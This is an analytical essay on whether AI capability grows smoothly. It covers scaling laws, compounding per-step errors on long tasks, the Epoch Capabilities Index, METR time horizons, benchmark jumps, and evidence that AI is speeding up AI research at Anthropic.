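Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but makes the length of task it can complete half the time ten times longer. A test of short tasks can therefore make progress appear to slow down when it hasn't. Each doubling of that length requires a smaller gain in accuracy. As the length goes from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the accuracy needed on each step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

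But under this formula, a model has to make a tenth as many errors to handle tasks ten times as long, and the loss curve gives little reason to expect that soon. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, each doubling of task length would take 87 times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), cites an estimate that better algorithms make each operation about three times as effective every year. Combined with the fourfold yearly growth in compute, that would double task length about every 22 months.

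Sinha and colleagues cite a much faster trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. So the errors that end long tasks may fall much faster than average loss, or much of the growth in task length may come from improvements that the loss curve doesn't measure.

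### When errors are not independent

Real errors don't follow the formula exactly. A reader commenting on Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article about how lower loss affects reliability, asks whether a model's errors are random slips, failures on scattered hard steps, or repeated failures caused by one missing skill.

Two models with the same average error per step can complete very different shares of their tasks, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model fails on 1% of steps, and each task requires 100 correct steps. If the errors are random, it completes about 37% of the tasks. If every task includes one step that requires a skill it lacks, it completes none, and learning that skill would take it to 100%. If it fails every step of one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the others, it completes 99%.

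The formula also leaves out models' ability to correct their own mistakes, but it may still be a fair approximation across a large mix of tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises another essay by Ord, which explains why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks: they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

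To measure how errors accumulate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

They tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed fewer than half of its tasks without error by turn 15. If its accuracy had held at 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, and the improvement showed no sign of slowing, though the team had too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

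The models became less accurate over successive turns, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. The researchers edited the record of previous turns to include more or fewer wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely a model was to make another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

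This effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of training it to predict text. These models' accuracy at turn 100 did not depend on the earlier answers. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning trains models to produce the right answer, whereas ordinary training teaches them to continue the text in front of them, including its mistakes.

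They also gave models many words at once and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.81%. A test of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them, even though GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long.

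The same experiment shows that capability can improve greatly without a reduction in loss. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could add only a handful of numbers when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which starts from the same base model but was trained to reason at length, could add over 100. Tracking only the base model's loss would have given no warning of this improvement.

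Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model can also add the numbers in any order, so adding 2,176 of them doesn't require 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before.

### The cost of each gain

Ord emphasised how much compute each improvement takes. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under Kaplan's law the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Better algorithms reduce the compute required by a constant factor each year, but don't make it grow more slowly with accuracy. In his view, the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

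His measure makes scaling look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts the unpredictability of text as the model's error. No amount of compute can halve the total loss of a model with a loss of 1.9 and a floor of 1.7. If we count only reducible loss, the part above the floor, the required compute grows as roughly the sixth or seventh power of the factor by which that loss is cut, which is still steep.

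Ord also accepted that real-world effects might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives an example about the compute used to run models. Spending $100,000 on a query instead of $100 might be poor value for most purposes, but excellent value if it solved an open research problem. The writer did not know whether there are thresholds above which extra spending has such large effects. Ord's argument shows that late reductions in loss are expensive, but they could still be important.

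Gundlach and colleagues went further and argued that models will become more alike. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leading developer that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. By their formula, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 nats after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, although the leader by then spends over 300,000 times as much.

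The same formula also supports the opposite conclusion. The poorer developer's reducible loss is about twice the leader's when the gap peaks and seven times the leader's after ten years. By then the two models have nearly converged if ability depends on the difference in loss. But if errors per step fall in proportion to reducible loss, the leader's model can complete tasks seven times as long as the other model can, and its advantage is still growing.

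Test scores don't settle which is right. Gundlach and colleagues found that the scores of cheap models had been getting closer to those of the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But scores also converge when the best models get close to the maximum score. When the team compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

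They also conceded that tiny differences in loss may sometimes correspond to large differences in capability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn its rules to predict them. A small advantage can also decide a contest, such as a running race. This exception matters for hacking, where an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Their argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and they were unsure whether it applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-written text.

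### Similar brains, different abilities

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why some people make major scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks, when human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two. Under Kaplan's law, doubling a model's parameters cuts its loss by only about 5%, so if brain volume works like parameter count, people should differ little in ability.

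One of his explanations is that the number of tasks a mind can do rises very fast as its loss approaches the floor. People with almost the same loss could then have very different abilities. If the number rose fast enough, it would cancel the diminishing returns in the scaling law, and a brain or model twice as large could do twice as many tasks.

But he also offered explanations that wouldn't support the late-bits claim. Harmful mutations might add noise to some people's brains, which would particularly hurt reasoning over many steps. Brains might differ in how well their connections are arranged. Or the differences might look large only because people focus on tasks where they differ and ignore those that everyone or no one can do. Millidge thought the late-bits explanation and the mutations were probably both involved. Commenters pointed out that brains also differ in many ways besides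 size, whereas researchers can enlarge a model and keep everything else the same. The human comparison is therefore weak evidence at best.

In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), Millidge argued that loss falls smoothly over a huge range of compute because natural data has patterns at every level of detail. Each rare pattern helps with few predictions, but there are many more rare patterns than common ones, so together the rare patterns help about as much as the common ones.

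Not all data is like this. Once a model has learned how biased a coin is, it has nothing more to learn from a long record of flips, however complicated the record looks. At the other extreme, if nearly all the useful information were in the finest details, no model of feasible size could distinguish the data from noise. Even with suitable data, progress stops if the model's design or training method prevents it from learning the rarer patterns.

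In Millidge's account, how late a model learns a capability also depends on its training data. His earlier essay, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), argued that models first learn the features that explain most of the variation in their data. Advanced mathematics is rare in web text, so models trained on that text learn it late. As an illustration, his 2026 essay put advanced mathematics at around the millionth place in the order of features. If a developer added enough mathematical text to move it up to the ten-thousandth place, a model with a hundredth of the parameters could learn it, assuming that the number of features a model learns grows in proportion to its size.

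This weakens the link that Gwern drew between the last bits of loss and intelligence. The last reductions in loss come from patterns that are rare in the training data, and developers choose that data. An ability that seems to need another hundredfold increase in scale could appear in the next model if the developer changed the data mixture.

### When the next model is only slightly better

If small late reductions in loss do produce large gains in capability, a small change in loss or in short-task scores is no reason to skip testing a new model. Suppose testers recognise a precursor when a model can complete 70 steps of a cyberattack half the time, and that the danger becomes uncorrectable at 700 steps. Between those points, accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.9%. If task length doubles every 22 months, as the loss curve alone would suggest, the warning time is six years. With METR's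 doubling time of seven months, it is just under two years. A new training method with as large an effect as the one that separated DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3 could take models from 70 steps to 700 in a single release, leaving no warning time.

If nostalgebraist's sliver exists, developers won't reach the most dangerous abilities by scaling up on ordinary text. They could still reach them through different data or reinforcement learning, but extrapolating the old loss curve wouldn't help predict when.

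If models converge in capability, there would be a different problem. Gundlach and colleagues describe a limited "governance window" in which only large organisations have the most capable models and can learn to make them safe. After that, people with small budgets could have similar models, including ones that help to design biological weapons. Many other dangerous models would then follow the first, and governments would have to prepare for them before the window closed.

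## Has frontier capability in fact grown smoothly?

Scaling laws don't include time as a variable, so measuring how capability has grown over time requires comparing models released years apart on a common scale. This is difficult because once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test no longer shows which is better.

### One score from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this problem. The index combines results from over three dozen benchmarks into a single score, using at least four benchmarks for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

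Frontier capability has grown faster since April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted the scores of later models. Two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the others 6. Some steadily accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape of the growth is uncertain.

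Reasoning models also started from a higher level. The record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1, a gain that would have taken non-reasoning models about two years. So the trend break in 2024 began with a jump, though it was far smaller than the ten years of progress at the earlier rate that AI Impacts required before recording a discontinuity.

Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and a straight line fitted to their Epoch AI scores passes within about two points of each, equivalent to about two months of progress. Epoch's margins of error for the recent models are wider than that. Earlier progress was less even. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, about 13 points above the GPT-3.5 models it replaced, and nearly a year passed before another model narrowly beat it.

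The latest record is above the line. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the 14-point line to early November gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 reached its score roughly five months early. One score isn't enough to tell whether this is a single jump or the start of a steeper line, although METR estimates that Anthropic's own pace has nearly doubled since October 2025 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Small differences between scores from different dates also mean little, because Epoch has changed its statistical method (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026), and Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in another.

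### Longer and longer tasks

METR updated its best-known chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR's new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

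The chart plots time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks which the model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the earlier values, from which one can work out how fast the horizon doubled between models:

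| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | under 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The speed-up between the first two intervals is well supported. Epoch AI found that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024, a few months after the bend in Epoch's own index. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

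The estimate in the last row is much less certain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, the low end implies a doubling time of eight months and the high end implies six weeks. METR's series has a trend break in 2024, but the old tasks can't show whether growth in early 2026 was steady or sped up further.

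The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tracks how well models carry out cyber tasks without human help. Its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put two models from that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, above the earlier trend. Since the models came from different companies, one lucky training run probably doesn't explain both results. But two models from the same few months aren't enough to tell whether hacking ability jumped once or began to grow faster. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 was within two points of the straight line on the ECI, so an ability that matters directly for security departed from its trend while the broad index stayed close to its own.

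### Two benchmarks that moved fast

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Extrapolating from the March score would have badly underestimated the later ones.

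Those three scores are comparable because they don't depend on software that a developer designed for its own model. The foundation also tested Astra with a harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that used OpenAI's features for managing long records of past moves. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The extra 37 points came from the harness, so a developer can sometimes raise a score sharply without training anything new.

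The other case is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and had cut this tier from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not for quite the same problems. The corrections may explain a little of the rise, but hardly most of it.

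### Why the index stays smooth when its parts don't

Benchmarks can jump even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. In the kind of model that Epoch uses for its mathematics index, the probability that an AI answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the AI's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose all the questions on a benchmark are equally difficult and *a* is 0.5 per ECI point. At 14 points a year, each row of this table comes about four months after the one above:

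| Ability minus difficulty (ECI points) | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.7% |
| −5 | 8% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +5 | 92% |
| +10 | 99% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but most of the gain in the score comes in the middle two intervals. The ECI draws on benchmarks of very different difficulty, so usually at least one benchmark's score is rising steeply while others are near zero or near the maximum. If a benchmark's questions varied more in difficulty, its score would rise more slowly.

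Scores can jump on one benchmark while the ECI rises at its usual rate. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 five and a half months apart, and they scored 155.0 and 161.6 on the ECI. That gain of 6.6 points is close to the roughly 6.5 expected at 14 points a year. On ARC-AGI-3, the same two models went from 0.5% to 30%.

This also means that forecasters can easily predict that many such jumps will happen, but have trouble predicting when. People design new benchmarks to be too hard for current models, so scores start near zero and must rise sharply at some point if progress continues. Predicting the timing requires knowing how difficult the benchmark is, which is hard to estimate while every model scores near zero.

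The formula gives each model a single ability, but real abilities improve at different rates, and an average can hide lagging ones, such as learning from experience, as well as fast ones, such as hacking. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools. It suggested that developers had not trained for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July describes a test based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from experience.

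Whether the line is straight also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. An index can put models in the right order without giving the true distances between them. If the step from 150 to 155 made a model slightly better at summarising documents, and the step from 155 to 160 made it able to run a cyberattack, the ECI would record two equal gains.

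### What was driving the line?

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pre-training loss on one set of held-out text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post on the figures, shows that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 over the same period, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from something other than lower loss.

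OpenAI acknowledged that the loss series uses a small set of text, and the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of measurement. But other evidence also suggests that pre-training was not the main source of recent gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% in under a year, and that this and similar gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

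Developers added reinforcement learning and more compute for reasoning before each answer. Ord estimated the returns to both from graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. To raise its score on a school mathematics competition from 20% to 80%, a model needed about 100 times as much compute for answering, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

Even at that rate, the early gains added little to the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase brings it to 10% and raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers had nearly run out of increases that add little to the total.

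Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, in experiments that took over 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here *R* is the share of problems solved after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning compute, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share solved before it, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1, it reaches 40% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 56% with ten times as much compute and almost 60% with a hundred times as much. Unlike a power law for loss, this curve has a stretch of rapid gains followed by a plateau that a developer can reach. Different training recipes had different ceilings, and a recipe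 that did better in short runs could do worse in long ones.

The plateau hasn't appeared in the ECI. In the eight months after Ord's essay, the record rose by 12 points, slightly faster than before. Some of that gain may have come from pre-training, since OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. If so, the straight line since 2024 combines gains from different sources, each with its own curve, and no scaling law predicts a line like that. Anyone who extends it is assuming that developers will find a new source of improvement whenever an old one runs out, and that the new one will raise the record at about the same rate.

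The renewed fall in loss may also have caused an abrupt change in capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thought a similarly sudden change was plausible in AI research. This is one company's account of its own model, and according to the blog post, the lower loss may not have caused the results, since OpenAI was improving other parts of its models at the same time.

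### Do the charts describe real work?

Some people on social media panicked when Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours on METR's chart in May 2026. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that fails half the time is not reliable, and that the chart covered only software tasks. He added that some of the improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters, and that Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI.

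Measuring time horizons at a 50% success rate, rather than a stricter one, makes them much longer but has less effect on how fast they grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Witkin, a harsher critic than Marcus, accepts in *Against the METR graph* that models have improved at a similar rate by either standard. If both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon.

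The 50% standard is also less misleading for attackers than for employees. A company can't use an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong, but a hacker who breaks in on half of their attempts is very effective.

Witkin's main objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real ones. Software can score them, they don't involve working with anybody else, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He therefore thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

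Naam (2026) tested this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing OpenAI's and Google's published figures on how their models perform in the companies' own research work with horizons that people had extrapolated from METR's chart using ECI scores. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When he matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

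This is strong evidence against reading "26.7 hours" as the length of job one can hand to an AI, but weaker evidence that progress in real work is slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's trend.

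An 80% horizon can stay short while this happens, because it depends heavily on the kinds of tasks the agents do worst. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Some requests may also be impossible as stated. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are.

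The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. OpenAI's success rates would understate progress if employees handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. The same article reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, a little above Epoch's figure of 14.

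The sceptics' point applies more to some dangerous abilities than to others, depending on the kind of task. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, which is why coding and mathematics have improved quickly and judgement has lagged. Breaking into a computer is more like coding than judgement, because the attacker usually finds out at once whether it worked.

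## What happens to the curves when AI speeds up AI research?

Premise 3 of the argument for warning time is that compute and know-how grow smoothly over calendar time. Until recently, people produced all the know-how, and the number of people working on AI changes gradually. If AI systems do part of the research, the pace of research also depends on how good those systems are, and each improvement brings the next one sooner.

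Suppose a company needs 1,000 researcher-years of work to raise its models' score by 10 points. With 1,000 human researchers, that takes a year. If AI doubles each researcher's output, it takes six months, and if AI multiplies output by ten, it takes about five weeks. A plot of score against research work done is the same straight line in all three cases. But in the tenfold case, a government that had counted on a year to prepare for those 10 points has five weeks, even though the score still rises without a jump.

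### When does the loop speed itself up?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought modelled what would happen once AI could do all AI research, with the amount of hardware held fixed. Software here means everything besides hardware that makes AI better, such as training methods, model design and data. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

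The balance between the two comes down to a ratio, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles once. Each doubling of software then requires 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the previous one, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

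| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |

When AI is doing all the research, progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1.

One can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language model software had been doubling about every six months, and concluded that this was probably faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1. But the six-month figure is a compromise between estimates of about eight months for training efficiency and about four months for the cost of running models. If research effort had also been doubling every six months, *r* would be 0.75 on the first estimate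 and 1.5 on the second. Whether one predicts that progress will explode or fizzle out can therefore depend on which efficiency one measures.

Forethought also considered two physical limits. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. If a training run takes three months, software can't double every six weeks through new training runs. It thought there were plausible ways around these limits, since better algorithms also shorten experiments and training. Regulations that apply above a certain amount of compute would miss such an acceleration, because the amount of compute needn't change.

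This model starts from full automation, which nobody has reached. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found it plausible that the company will be near full automation by the end of 2027. Until research is fully automated, the work people still do limits the overall gain. If coding takes up half of research time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research overall becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

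### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on partial automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and the efficiency of training methods over time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

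Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that it could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

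METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives the new slope as 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. That is close to the 14 that Epoch found for the whole frontier after the slope changed in 2024.

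Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores were too low, the estimate of 1.9 is too high.

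Anthropic's own published figures had been lower but were rising. Benzinga (2026) reported that in its August risk report, the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. However, Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

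All of these estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so they support each other less than estimates from separate sources would. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

The speed-up surprised specialists. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Extending Anthropic's straight line in October 2025 would have given a prediction of about half the gain over the next year.

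### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so before the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure came from AI, and without AI Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

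The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. Anyone can refit the published benchmark scores, but the evidence for the cause is mostly redacted. The rest is largely employees' reports about themselves. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

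Other evidence suggests that such answers run high. In a May survey of AI users by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times, but an increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic had earlier mentioned a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely.

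A less subjective measure is the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagreed with him.

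AI probably did not start the acceleration by itself. METR thought other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have set it off but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check. dprkay found that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report named hiring as one of the main factors. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favoured explanation, revealing only that it was not AI.

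METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It was not confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It also said its estimate of the acceleration might be too high, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and AI was taking over more of the research, so the estimate might also be too low.

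One possible bottleneck is the cost of AI labour. dprkay reads an OpenAI graph as showing that token spending by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. If it kept doubling at that rate for another six months, it would reach about $240,000 a day.

### A one-off gain or a compounding loop?

Suppose Anthropic did gain 29 points in a year, when the old pace would have given it 15. A single extra gain of 14 points would produce that total. So would a lasting doubling of the pace, or the first year of a loop that goes on accelerating (here by half again each year). The three cases look alike after one year and very different after three:

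| What happened | Points gained after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single gain of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| A pace that rises by half every year | 29 | 73 | 138 |

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a single gain. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once at Mythos and the rate of progress did not otherwise change. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation, because they continue along the steeper line.

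A jump combined with a steeper slope fits better. When dprkay refitted METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully exclude the jump, because compute could have grown at its usual rate over the whole period while one model got more than its share. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The margins of error are wide enough that the bends may be noise.

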